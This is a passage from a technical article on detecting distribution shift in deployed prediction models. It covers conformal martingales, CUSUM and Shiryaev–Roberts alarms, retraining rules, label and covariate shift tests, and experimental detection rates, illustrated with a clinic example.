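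The Simple Jumper loses only about 0.4% of its wealth per case, but these losses also compound. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, its median wealth after a million normal cases was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. Computers can't store a number that small in the usual format, so programs have to work with logarithms or rescale the wealth periodically.

Vovk and colleagues therefore adapt two older methods of detecting changes. The CUSUM procedure, which Page introduced in 1954, measures how much the wealth has grown since its lowest earlier point. If Sₙ is the wealth after n cases, its statistic is the largest value of Sₙ/Sᵢ over all earlier moments i. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up these ratios instead of taking the largest. This is equivalent to adding a new stake of 1 before every case and betting it together with the existing money. Losses from before the change then hardly matter, because the later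 stakes were not exposed to them.

The Shiryaev–Roberts tester adds a unit to its total for every case and all bets are fair, so the expected total after n normal cases is n. If the tester raises an alarm when the total reaches c, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least c cases. The same bound holds for CUSUM, because its statistic is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts total. But both procedures will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas a test based on Ville's inequality has a 95% chance of never raising one.

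The thresholds are not comparable either. A threshold of 20 would allow a false alarm every 20 cases on average. A clinic that sees 200 patients a month and accepts one false alarm in ten years would need a threshold of 24,000. At that threshold, the clinic would detect a run of p-values of 0.1 within 27 cases, no matter how many normal patients came before.

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts give an exact bound on the average time to a false alarm. Hallberg Szabadváry describes them as giving up exact false alarm control, but that is true only of control over ever raising a false alarm. For a model that will run for many years, the bound on the average time may be the more useful guarantee, if a false alarm leads to nothing worse than an audit. But the time to a false alarm varies widely. Vovk and colleagues simulated 100,000 normal streams with a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of one million. The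 mean time to a false alarm was about 1.1 million cases, but a quarter of the alarms came before case 320,000.

### Deciding when to retrain

Vovk and colleagues combine these procedures into a rule for when to retrain a model. They divide the training data into three parts and train a separate model on each pair of parts. Each of these models has its own martingale, which starts with the part left out of training and continues with the new data. A fourth model, trained on all three parts, makes the actual predictions.

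In the simplest version, the user retrains as soon as any of the three martingales reaches 100. If nothing changes, each has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the chance of a needless retraining is at most 3%. With a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the wine data, all three martingales began to rise steeply soon after the first red wines and ended near 10⁷⁰.

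Two schedules have been proposed for longer use, and both raise an alarm only when at least two of the three martingales do. The expected number of martingales that raise a false alarm is at most 0.03, so the probability that at least two do is at most half that, or 1.5%.

In the variable schedule, the user also retrains when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach the model's intended lifespan, measured in cases. The fixed schedule is for users who plan their retraining dates and want to depart from them only on strong evidence. It uses CUSUM with a threshold chosen by simulation. For a lifespan of one million cases, a threshold of 400,000 gives a false alarm in fewer than 1% of normal streams. These alarms and the alarms at a wealth of 100 together carry at most a 3% risk of an unnecessary early retraining.

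The procedures differ little when the change comes early. In an experiment with 1,000 white wines before the first red one, the median delay was 70 wines with a wealth threshold of 100, 68 with a CUSUM threshold of 10,000, and 64 with a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of one million. Vovk and colleagues also consider a CUSUM threshold of 4n after n cases. They calculate that this overtakes the plain wealth threshold of 100 after about 900 cases.

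### Contamination of the comparison pool

The growing pool keeps the p-values independent, but it also weakens the evidence after a change. Shifted cases enter the pool and make later shifted cases look normal, a problem statisticians call contamination.

Suppose the pool holds 100 normal cases when a change occurs, and every new score is higher than all the old ones. The first new p-value is below 0.01. Each new case then joins the pool, so by the hundredth, half of the pool is new and the p-value can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. By the nine hundredth, the average is 0.45, although the new cases still differ from the old ones as much as they did at first. A martingale that hasn't reached its threshold by then probably never will, and a clinic with a small initial pool is most at risk of missing the change.

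In one of Vovk and colleagues' runs on the wine data, which used the size of the prediction error as the score, the wealth stopped growing about 900 wines after the change to red wine because red wine was no longer unusual. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts don't prevent this, since they use the same p-values.

The obvious remedy, comparing every new case with the same reference data, makes the p-values dependent again, so ordinary bets on them are no longer fair. With 99 reference cases, the average p-value of all later normal patients typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03, only because of which cases happened to be in the reference data. A tester who noticed this bias and bet on it could reach a wealth of 20 after about 600 normal patients. Three methods from 2026 solve this problem in different ways.

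### The conditional martingale

Shaer, Bar, Prinster and Romano make the tester pay for the uncertainty about the reference data. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), who build on this method in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, give its betting function as

f(p) = 1 + κ(η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε).

η is the size and direction of the bet, between −1 and 1, and κ is a scaling factor that keeps the result from becoming negative. The penalty |η|ε is new. Its margin ε bounds how far the p-values can be off because the reference sample is finite. A standard inequality gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for n reference cases, where δ is the probability that the bound fails. For δ = 5%, the margin is 0.136 with 100 reference cases and 0.043 with 1,000.

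The wealth can grow steadily only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than this margin. The change described earlier lowers the average to 0.42, which is too small a difference for a reference set of 100 cases. The clinic would need roughly 270. A method that avoids contamination this way can therefore miss moderate changes altogether if there are few reference cases.

If the bound holds for the reference data, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Over all possible reference samples, the chance is at most α + (1 − α)δ, which is 9.75% if α and δ are both 5%. A clinic could keep this total below 5% by setting both to 2.5%.

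The tester can't set δ to zero. Kuang and Xia (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that a test is useless if it limits the probability of a false alarm to α for every possible reference sample and every distribution, because it would then detect any given change with probability at most α.

### Predictive rank martingales

Kuang and Xia avoid the penalty by working out exactly how the p-values depend on each other. Placed in order, n reference scores leave n + 1 gaps in which a new score can fall, counting the two open ends. Before monitoring starts, all gaps are equally likely. After t − 1 new cases, the probability that the next one falls into a particular gap is

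(1 + number of earlier new cases in that gap) / (n + t).

Each case in a gap is a sign that the gap is wide, so the next case is more likely to fall there too. In the batch example with nine reference cases, a first patient who scores above all of them raises the second patient's chance of doing so from 1/10 to 2/11, which is why the joint probability is 1/55. The formula holds for any distribution of the scores, provided the cases are independent draws from it.

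Since the tester knows these probabilities, they can again make fair bets. The tester assigns a number to each position in the ranking, subtracts its expected value under the formula, and bets on the difference. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm, averaged over the reference data, is then at most α, without any margin of error.

Kuang and Xia use two ways of numbering the positions. "Order" numbers rise from the lowest to the highest position and respond to scores that move up or down. "Dispersion" numbers are high at both ends and low in the middle, so they respond to scores that spread out or draw together. A tester can put half of the initial wealth on each and end up with at least half the wealth that the better one would have produced alone.

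In simulations with 1,000 reference cases and shifts in the mean, the order version reached 80% power with 10% to 23% fewer cases than the conditional martingale. When only the spread or shape of the distribution changed, the order version and the conditional and standard martingales detected almost none of the changes within 1,000 cases, while the dispersion version detected nearly all of them.

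A fixed reference set only partly prevents evidence from fading here. As shifted cases accumulate in certain gaps, the formula raises the probability of those gaps, so further cases there become less surprising. The expected payoff of a bet falls in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), so with 1,000 reference cases it halves after about 1,000 monitored ones. For late changes, Kuang and Xia's upper bound on the detection delay also includes a term that grows with the square root of the number of normal cases before the change.

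They also prove a limit on the power of any test that controls false alarms without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and their mean has already shifted by 0.3 standard deviations when monitoring begins. With 30 reference cases, no such test at the 5% level can have more than about 50% power, even if it runs forever. With 100, the limit is about 91%. The new distribution can eventually be learned in full from the stream, but the reference cases are the only data on the old one.

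### Dividing the stake over start dates

The conditional martingale still loses money before a change, and the penalty increases the loss. Liu and colleagues show that, for any constant bet, the expected detection delay grows in proportion to the length of the normal period. Shaer and colleagues reduce the losses by not betting during a warm-up period and ignoring very small bets, but the best settings depend on when the change comes, which the tester doesn't know.

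Liu and colleagues instead divide the initial wealth into infinitely many parts, one for each possible start date. Each part stays in cash until its date and then starts betting, so the part that starts right after the change has lost nothing beforehand. Later dates get smaller parts, but Liu and colleagues make the sizes shrink as slowly as they can while keeping the total at 1. The first part gets 37% of the wealth, and the part that starts after 1,000 normal cases gets about 1/69,000.

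Once a part has started, it bets using Cover's universal portfolio, a method from investment theory. Liu and colleagues treat the largest bet on high p-values, the largest bet on low ones and cash as three assets. The universal portfolio spreads its money over all fixed mixtures of the three, and after m cases its wealth is at least 1/(2m + 1) of the best mixture's wealth. With this method, the user has to choose only α and δ.

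Dividing the stake also works with simpler bets. The table shows how many consecutive p-values of 0.1 it takes to raise an alarm when each part uses the bet 1.5 − p. For the divided stake, the table counts only the part that starts right after the change, so the true numbers are somewhat lower. The calculation ignores contamination.

| Normal cases before the change | One fixed bet, typical case | Stake divided over start dates, at most | Shiryaev–Roberts with threshold 24,000, at most |
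|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| 100 | 23 | 33 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 144 | 43 | 27 |
| 10,000 | about 1,350 | 51 | 27 |

Dividing the stake is a disadvantage if the change comes early, but it helps after a long normal period because the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of that period's length. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay of the original conditional martingale rose from 24 cases after an immediate change to 216 after 4,000 normal cases. The delay of the divided version rose by only two to four cases each time the normal period became 2.7 times as long. Tests on corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C showed a similar pattern.

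Liu and colleagues also prove that no test can do fundamentally better if its chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below α, because that chance must be spread over an unlimited future. If the cases between t and 2t are divided into windows of d cases, the false alarm chances of these windows add up to at most α, so at least one window has a chance of no more than about αd/t. Raising an alarm in that window requires evidence that would be equally rare without a change. Each case after the change adds a fixed amount of evidence on average, so the number of cases required grows with the logarithm of t/α. This holds even if the tester knows both the old and the new distribution exactly.

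The Shiryaev–Roberts column stays constant because that procedure adds new money for every case instead of dividing a single stake. If a clinic wants a guarantee against ever raising a false alarm, its test will detect changes more slowly as time passes, but the delay grows only logarithmically, so this matters little in practice. The changes that the bets miss may matter more. Liu and colleagues use straight-line bets, which, like the Simple Jumper, are weak against changes that leave the average p-value at 0.5. Kuang and Xia's dispersion bets can detect such changes, but their guarantee for late changes is weaker, and neither team tested its method against the other's.

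## How well do the tests detect label shift and covariate shift?

When the new referrals raise the share of ill patients from 10% to 30%, the number of cases the clinic needs to detect the change depends on what it compares. True labels give the strongest signal but arrive late, while the model's diagnoses are available immediately. Counting the cases whose prediction set omits the true label also requires true labels, but it measures the loss of coverage directly.

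### Sample sizes for the clinic

Suppose the clinic wants 80% power at a significance level of 5%, with as many old patients as new ones. If some feature has a share of p₁ among the old patients and p₂ among the new ones, and p̄ is the average of the two, a standard approximation for the number of patients per group is

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)².

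The term with 1.96 sets a threshold that the observed difference would exceed only 5% of the time by chance alone. The term with 0.84 adds enough margin for a real difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time.

For the true labels, p₁ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.3 and p̄ = 0.2. The numerator is (1.96 × 0.566 + 0.84 × 0.548)² = 2.46, and dividing by 0.2² = 0.04 gives 61.5, so the clinic needs 62 patients per group. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

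| What the clinic compares | Share before | Share after | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels: ill | 10% | 30% | 62 |
| Diagnoses of illness, sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 17% | 31% | 145 |
| Diagnoses of illness, sensitivity 60%, specificity 90% | 15% | 25% | 250 |
| Misses of the prediction sets | 10% | 16.7% | 407 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model diagnoses as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it diagnoses as healthy. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the model diagnoses illness in 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17% of patients before the referrals and in 0.8 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 31% afterwards. The row with 60% sensitivity shows the weaker model from the chi-squared example.

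At 200 patients a month, the clinic sees the 145 new patients needed for the test on diagnoses in about three weeks and can then run it straight away. The other test needs only 62 patients, who arrive in nine days, but it also needs their biopsy results. If those take three months, the test on diagnoses is much faster.

Detecting a shift from misses takes the longest, at two months plus the wait for labels. The clinic also needs old labelled cases that were not used in calibration, because the threshold is set so that about 10% of the calibration scores fall above it. With only 99 such cases, no number of new patients would bring the power to 80%. The earlier check on 100 recent prediction sets avoided this problem by treating the old coverage as exactly 90% and testing only for a fall. With that assumption and a one-sided test, roughly 150 new labels are enough.

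### Why the signal shrinks without labels

Let π be the share of ill patients. The share of patients whom the model diagnoses as ill is

sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π.

Under a label shift, ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, so sensitivity and specificity don't change. The change in the diagnosis rate is therefore the change in π multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This factor is 0 for a model that guesses and 0.7 for the better model, which turns a rise of 20 percentage points into one of 14. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a factor of 0.7 roughly doubles it and a factor of 0.5 quadruples it.

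The same formula applies to misses. The prediction sets miss 40% of ill patients and 6.7% of healthy ones, so the factor is 0.40 − 0.067 = 0.333. If the two miss rates were equal, the factor would be 0 and the test would have no power against the label shift. Coverage wouldn't change either, so failing to detect the shift would not harm the clinic.

Lipton, Wang and Smola's black-box shift detection extends this to any number of labels. The name refers to the fact that the method requires only the model's outputs, not access to its inner workings. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model predicts label i when the true label is j. Under a label shift C stays the same, so

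change in predicted frequencies = C × change in true frequencies.

If C has an inverse, the left side can be zero only if the true frequencies haven't changed. With two labels, the determinant of C is sensitivity + specificity − 1, so C has an inverse unless the model's diagnoses are unrelated to the truth. With three labels, C may have no inverse even if the model is useful. Suppose the model separates healthy patients from those with pneumonia perfectly but calls any pneumonia "viral" or "bacterial" at random. The columns for the two kinds of pneumonia are then identical, so a shift from viral to bacterial cases doesn't change how often the model predicts each label.

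The inverse also estimates the new frequencies. A diagnosis rate of 31% implies that (31% − 10%) / 0.7 = 30% of patients are ill, which the clinic needs to know to weight its calibration scores. But dividing by 0.7 enlarges the sampling error, and with 145 new patients the estimate has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points.

All of this assumes a pure label shift. If the share of ill patients stayed at 10% but a new scanner lowered the model's specificity from 90% to 74%, the diagnosis rate would also rise to 31%. The clinic can't tell from the diagnoses whether the share of ill patients or the scanner has changed, and weighting the calibration scores would be the wrong response to a faulty scanner.

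### Separating label shift from changes within a label

If the clinic has true labels, it can tell the two shifts apart. In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) splits the evidence against exchangeability into one part for label shift and another for changes in the inputs that belong to a given label. He calls the second kind of change "concept shift", a term also used for a change in how labels depend on inputs. His example is a new variant of Covid-19 that causes different symptoms.

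The test for changes within a label ranks each new case only among earlier cases with the same label. An influenza wave may triple the number of ill patients, but each new ill patient is still equally likely to take any place in the ranking of ill patients. The p-values therefore stay independent and uniform however the label frequencies change, and even if the labels follow a strict pattern. Vovk gives the example of handwritten English, where "u" almost always follows "q", but one handwritten "a" may still be exchangeable with another.

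The test for label shift instead gives all cases with the same label the same score, such as the median score for that label, and ranks the new case among all earlier cases. Vovk proves that if the data are exchangeable and the two tests break ties with independent random numbers, all the p-values from both tests are independent and uniform. The product of the two tests' martingales is then also a martingale for testing exchangeability, and its logarithm is the sum of the evidence for label shift and the evidence for changes within labels.

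Vovk tried this on the USPS dataset of 9,298 scanned handwritten digits, which researchers already knew was not exchangeable. He scored each image by its distance to the most similar other image and bet using a version of the Simple Jumper. The martingale for changes within labels ended at about 10⁵⁵ and the product at more than 10⁹³, so the martingale for label frequencies ended at roughly 10³⁸. The digits therefore changed both in how often they occurred and in how they looked. The best earlier martingale for this dataset, which Vovk quotes in a previous version of the paper, ended at just over 10¹⁸. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since he chose the jumping rate because it worked reasonably well on these data.

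For the clinic, large wealth from the test on label frequencies without growth in the test within labels would suggest a change in referrals, while growth within labels would suggest a change in something like the scanner. Prediction sets that use a separate threshold for each label need new calibration only after a change within a label. However, ranking within labels accumulates evidence slowly for rare labels. When 10% of patients are ill, 100 patients contribute only about ten ranks for illness.

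### Betting with a few labels

Vovk's method requires the true label of every case. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) presents a test for streams in which only a few cases have labels. The test uses an e-statistic, which is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can therefore serve as the factor by which a fair bet multiplies the tester's wealth.

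At each step, the tester receives a small batch of labelled cases and a larger batch without labels. The test then works as follows.

1. Fit a model to the labelled cases and use it to predict the labels of the others.
2. Compute a number K₀ that is larger when more of the predictions are "ill".
3. Draw M complete datasets of the same size from the old distribution, and repeat the two steps above on each to obtain K₁, …, K_M.
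4. Multiply the wealth by e = (M + 1)K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M).

If nothing has changed, the real dataset is exchangeable with the M simulated ones. Each of the M + 1 numbers is then equally likely to be the real one, so the M + 1 possible values of e average exactly 1. With K₀ = 4 and three simulated values of 2, 1 and 1, e = 4 × 4/8 = 2, and the wealth doubles. The false alarm guarantee holds however bad the model's predictions are, because the simulated datasets go through the same procedure as the real one.

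The same e-statistic can test for label shift or for concept shift (in the usual sense, not Vovk's), depending on what the tester assumes. If the distribution of inputs within each label has stayed the same, a rejection means that the label frequencies have changed. If the overall distribution of inputs has stayed the same, a rejection means that the relation between label and input has changed. Unlike Vovk's split, the test can't show which assumption is right.

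In simulations, Tenzer and colleagues raised the frequency of a label from 50% to 52% and gave the test 15 labelled cases per step. This change is so small that a one-sided test with a fixed sample size would need about 3,900 labels, or nearly 260 steps, to detect it with 80% power. They combined their e-statistic with several existing tests, which is valid because a weighted average of e-statistics is also an e-statistic. Adding theirs raised the power most when the correlation between label and input was 0.3 and each step had 30 unlabelled cases. With a correlation of 0.7 and 135 unlabelled cases, a test of the inputs alone was already very powerful. For concept shift, where the inputs alone carry no signal, the new test was more powerful than any of the others.

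They also tested whether more Californians had private health insurance in 2019 than in 2017, using 50 labelled and 100 unlabelled people per step. The e-statistic again outperformed the existing methods, although it used only two simulated datasets per step (M = 2). With this setting, e is always below 3, so the wealth needs at least three steps to reach 20.

To show that their test has power, Tenzer and colleagues prove that e averages more than 1 after a change when inputs and labels are two-valued. This does not guarantee that the tester's wealth will grow over repeated bets. If each bet multiplies wealth by 2 or 0.4 with equal probability, the average factor is 1.2, but a typical pair of bets leaves the tester with 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the original wealth. Tenzer and colleagues leave the growth rate to future work.

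A clinic would also have to simulate the M datasets from its old records, which describe the old distribution only approximately. The false alarm probability can then exceed α by up to the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of all data seen so far. Small errors at each step can add up, so a long stream requires many old records.

### What determines the power against covariate shift

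A label shift changes a handful of frequencies. A covariate shift can affect any of thousands of measurements, and the tester seldom knows which.

Whether it is better to test measurements separately or together depends on how the change is spread over them. If only one measurement rises by 0.3 standard deviations, and the clinic tests only that one, it needs about 175 patients per group for 80% power. If it tests 1,000 independent measurements separately, the stricter threshold from a Bonferroni correction raises this to about 530. A test that adds up the squared differences of all 1,000 needs about 2,600, because random variation in the 999 unchanged measurements obscures the change. Kernel tests such as the maximum mean discrepancy can have the same problem. But if all 1,000 measurements rise by 0.3 standard deviations, the summed test needs only about three patients per group, compared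 with about 28 for the separate tests.

The share of cases affected matters even more. If a measurement rises by one standard deviation in every patient, the test needs 16 patients per group to detect it. If it rises in only one patient in ten, the average rises by a tenth as much, and the test needs about a hundred times as many patients. When the affected cases are more extreme than any old case, the clinic can count them instead of comparing averages, and detecting a rise from 0% to 10% takes 74 patients per group. Rabanser and colleagues likewise suggest that outlier detection may work better when few cases are affected.

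Compressing the data to fewer measurements per case makes a test more powerful if the compressed data retain the shift. A nonconformity score reduces each case to a single number, and a test on these scores can detect a covariate shift only if the new cases are harder or easier for the model. If a clinic's patients are 20 years older but the model's errors have the same distribution as before, the scores also have the same distribution, and coverage doesn't change.

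Suppose instead that a model predicts a blood value with normally distributed errors, which are 20% larger in older patients. Coverage then falls from 90% to 83%. Comparing the mean absolute error detects this with about 270 patients per group, while comparing misses takes about 370. Comparing scores takes fewer patients here because a miss shows only whether an error exceeds the threshold.

### Detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

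Rabanser and colleagues measured these effects on two standard sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's colour photographs, each with ten classes. They altered the test sets, for example by adding noise to the images, rotating and shifting them, or removing images of one class. Most of the changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They compared samples of 10 to 10,000 test images with unaltered ones at a significance level of 5%. The neural networks they used are now dated, but the experiment is still a useful comparison of the methods on the same data.

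The table shows how often each method detected a change, averaged over all the shifts.

| Data and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, maximum mean discrepancy | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Images compressed by an untrained neural network, maximum mean discrepancy | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Model's class probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
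| Model's predicted classes, chi-squared test | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Tests on the model's class probabilities gave the best results with 50 or more images, even though Lipton and colleagues designed the method for label shift and most of the shifts were of other kinds. Using only the predicted class lost much of the power. The domain classifier did badly with up to 100 images, probably because the half used for training was too small.

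The type of change mattered more than the method. These are the detection rates for the class probabilities.

| Change | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, shift and zoom | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Large rotation, shift and zoom | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Removal of images from one class | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
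| Only one class left, plus medium rotation, shift and zoom | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure appears to come from 30 runs (five random splits, three shares of affected images and two datasets), so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

The averages also hide large differences. In the row for removal from one class, Rabanser and colleagues removed 10%, 50% or all of the images of that class. Removing all of them lowers the class's frequency from 10% to 0%. By the sample-size formula, a comparison of true labels would detect this with 74 images per group. Removing half lowers the frequency to 5.3%, which takes about 490 images to detect. Removing a tenth lowers it only to 9.1%, which takes about 16,400, more than the experiment had. The detection rate of 70% with 10,000 images therefore probably means that the test almost always detected the two larger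 removals and rarely detected the smallest.

Across all changes, the detection rate also rose with the share of affected images. With 1,000 images, tests on the class probabilities detected 54% of the changes that affected a tenth of the images, 72% of those that affected half, and 84% of those that affected all of them.

The tests also detected an unplanned shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, a split that most users treat as random. Rabanser and colleagues found that the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set. For the sixes alone, the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

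### Detection delays on corrupted photographs

For streams, the most detailed results come from Liu and colleagues, whose method divides the tester's stake across all possible start dates. They used ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, at the highest severity. Their tests required no labels. They scored each photograph by the entropy of a classifier's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. A stream began with up to 8,000 clean photographs, and every photograph after that was corrupted.

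The table shows the median detection delay, counted in corrupted photographs, when the corruption starts after 8,000 clean ones. The power, in brackets, is the share of runs in which the test raised an alarm within 2,000 corrupted photographs.

| Reference photographs | Divided stake | Original conditional martingale | Standard martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 115 (92%) | 388 (91%) | 251 (100%) |
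| 250 | 72 (95%) | 296 (94%) | 272 (100%) |
| 500 | 62 (100%) | 264 (100%) | 261 (100%) |
| 1,000 | 51 (100%) | 245 (100%) | 264 (100%) |
| 4,000 | 44 (100%) | 229 (100%) | 229 (100%) |

The divided stake was by far the fastest after such a long normal period, but with few reference photographs it missed some changes. The original conditional martingale did too, because both methods include the margin for uncertainty about the reference data. With 100 reference photographs this margin is about 0.14, and a change in brightness often moved the average p-value by less. The standard martingale has no such margin, and its comparison pool had grown to thousands of clean photographs by the time of the change. With only 100 reference photographs, it was also slightly faster than the divided stake after 1,000 clean photographs, with a median delay of 81 versus 91. A clinic with few calibration cases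 may therefore do better with the standard martingale, provided the change doesn't come too early.

Delays also varied with the kind of corruption. These are the medians with 1,000 reference photographs.

| Corruption | Divided stake, immediate change | Divided stake, after 1,000 clean | Divided stake, after 8,000 clean | Original conditional martingale, after 8,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 18 | 42 | 55 | 250 |
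| Blur | 17 | 38 | 45 | 221 |
| Weather | 12 | 28 | 31 | 165 |
| Digital | 28 | 89 | 131 | 426 |

Digital corruptions, such as heavy image compression, took the longest to detect. Liu and colleagues also calculated the delay for a tester who knows the date of the change and the best constant bet. Even this tester needed 19 photographs to detect digital corruptions, compared with between 6 and 9 for the others, so the betting rule is not the main reason for the delay. Digital corruptions evidently change the entropy less, and a score that responded to them more strongly would help all the methods.

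False alarms were rare. On 300 streams of 8,500 to 12,400 clean photographs, the divided stake raised one false alarm and the original conditional martingale raised none. The standard martingale raised false alarms on 1% to 3% of the streams, depending on the number of reference photographs. Its false alarm rate was 10% in the main experiment with 4,000 reference photographs, but this came from one of only ten clean sequences, which all 15 corruptions shared, so it is weak evidence that the true rate is too high.

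These delays are for a severe change that begins abruptly and affects every photograph. Liu and colleagues also simulated a gradual drift in which the average score rose by 0.015 standard deviations per case. When the drift began after 4,000 normal cases, the divided stake took a median of 88 cases to detect it, by which time the average had risen by about 1.3 standard deviations. A clinic's scanner that deteriorates slowly could therefore be badly affected by the time of the alarm.

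### The most powerful score for a known change

If the tester knows what the change will be, the best possible score for a case z is the likelihood ratio q(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the probability of z under the old distribution and q(z) is its probability under the new one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that rejects for large values of this ratio has the most power among all tests with the same false alarm rate.

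The lemma also applies to conformal p-values. Suppose a tester sees n calibration cases and one new case without knowing which one is new. If the cases are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one. If the new case comes from q and the others are independent draws from p, the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to q(zᵢ) multiplied by p(zⱼ) for every other case j, and therefore to q(zᵢ)/p(zᵢ). By the lemma, the most powerful test rejects when the new case has one of the highest ratios, which is the test given by the conformal p-value with the likelihood ratio as its score. No other test that controls false alarms for every exchangeable distribution has more power, because a random ordering of any fixed n + 1 cases is exchangeable, so such a test must control false alarms there too.

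In the clinic, the likelihood ratio is 30%/10% = 3 for an ill patient and 70%/90% = 0.78 for a healthy one. These are the same numbers as the weights that would restore coverage. If the true label is unknown, the ratio for a patient's inputs under a label shift is

3 × P(ill) + 0.78 × (1 − P(ill)),

where P(ill) is the correct probability of illness given those inputs before the shift. A patient with a 90% probability of illness has a ratio of 2.78, and one with a 50% probability has a ratio of 1.89. The model might diagnose both as ill, which discards the difference between them. This helps explain why the class probabilities were so much more powerful than the predicted classes in *Failing Loudly*.

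Under covariate shift, the distribution of labels given the inputs stays the same, so the likelihood ratio q/p of new to old data depends only on the inputs. If a domain classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new cases, the probability it assigns to "new" divided by the probability it assigns to "old" estimates this ratio. With enough training data, a test based on the classifier should therefore come close to the most powerful test, but with 100 images the estimate is poor.

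For a batch of new cases, the best statistic is the sum of their log ratios. In the example where prediction errors grow by 20%, this means comparing mean squared errors, which takes about 240 patients per group. Comparing absolute errors takes about 270, and comparing misses takes about 370.

The optimum applies only to the change the tester has in mind. If the clinic uses the ratios of 3 and 0.78 but the share of ill patients falls to 5%, high ratios become rarer, and a one-sided test will reject less often than if nothing had changed.

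When the new distribution is unknown, the tester can learn a score from the data. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) uses this approach to estimate when a change occurred in a finished sequence. For each possible date, the method ranks the earlier cases among themselves and the later cases among themselves, and keeps the date if both sets of ranks look uniform. The scores for the earlier cases can come from a model that uses the later cases freely, as long as it treats all the earlier cases alike. A poor model leaves more dates in the result but doesn't invalidate it. A clinic could compare the remaining dates with its records of new referrals and equipment. The method assumes there was exactly one change, so the clinic should first test whether there was any change.

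## When does a test give the wrong answer?

The most powerful score for one change can be useless for another, and no single test can detect every departure from exchangeability. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of why. Suppose someone flips one coin, then switches to a coin with a different bias for all later flips. The sequence isn't exchangeable, but all the evidence for this is in the first flip. If the first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second 50%, heads on the first flip is only 1.8 times as likely as with a fair coin. A test at the 5% level can therefore have a power of at most 1.8 × 5% = 9%, however many flips follow.

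Missing a change that affects only one case would do a clinic little harm. The error is more serious if evidence of a change keeps accumulating and the test doesn't use it.

### Patterns in the order of the cases

Ramdas and colleagues therefore look for a narrower kind of departure, in which each observation depends on the one before it (a Markov chain). Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2022), in *Conformal testing*, tried several tests on Markov chains of 10,000 zeros and ones. Each observation repeats the previous one with probability 60% in the harder version and 90% in the easier one. Zeros and ones are equally common in the long run, but they come in longer streaks than independent flips would produce.

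The Simple Jumper performed poorly on both versions at all three jumping rates tested. With the observation itself as the score, a one gives a small p-value and a zero gives a large one. The p-values then average about 0.5, and about half of them are below 0.5, so neither a bet on small values nor a bet on large ones wins for long. The evidence against exchangeability is in the order of the p-values, because each one tends to fall on the same side of 0.5 as the one before.

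Vovk and colleagues also tested a martingale that bets on whether consecutive p-values fall in the same half of the interval from 0 to 1. On the harder data, it multiplies the wealth by 1.2 if they do and by 0.8 if they don't. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by about 0.02 per observation, so the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 150 observations. The test by Ramdas and colleagues, which counts the transitions between consecutive values, reached a final value of about 10⁹⁰ on the same data.

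But that test also misses some patterns. Ramdas and colleagues show that its evidence against exchangeability falls towards zero on the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, despite the obvious pattern. After either digit, the next is equally often 0 or 1, just as in fair coin flips. A test has to use the observation two steps back to detect the pattern.

To cover such cases, Ramdas and colleagues divide the initial stake among tests that look back one step, two steps, three steps and so on. The first gets 61% of the stake and the second 15%. If the evidence from any of these tests grows without limit, so does the total. A test that looks two steps back roughly doubles its wealth with every observation of the repeating sequence, so starting with 15% of the stake delays the alarm by only about three observations.

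### When tests disagree

On MAPIE's dataset with an abrupt shift, the Simple Jumper again fails to reject exchangeability, while the other five tests reject it. According to MAPIE, the shift produces many very low and many very high p-values, a kind of change that straight-line bets miss.

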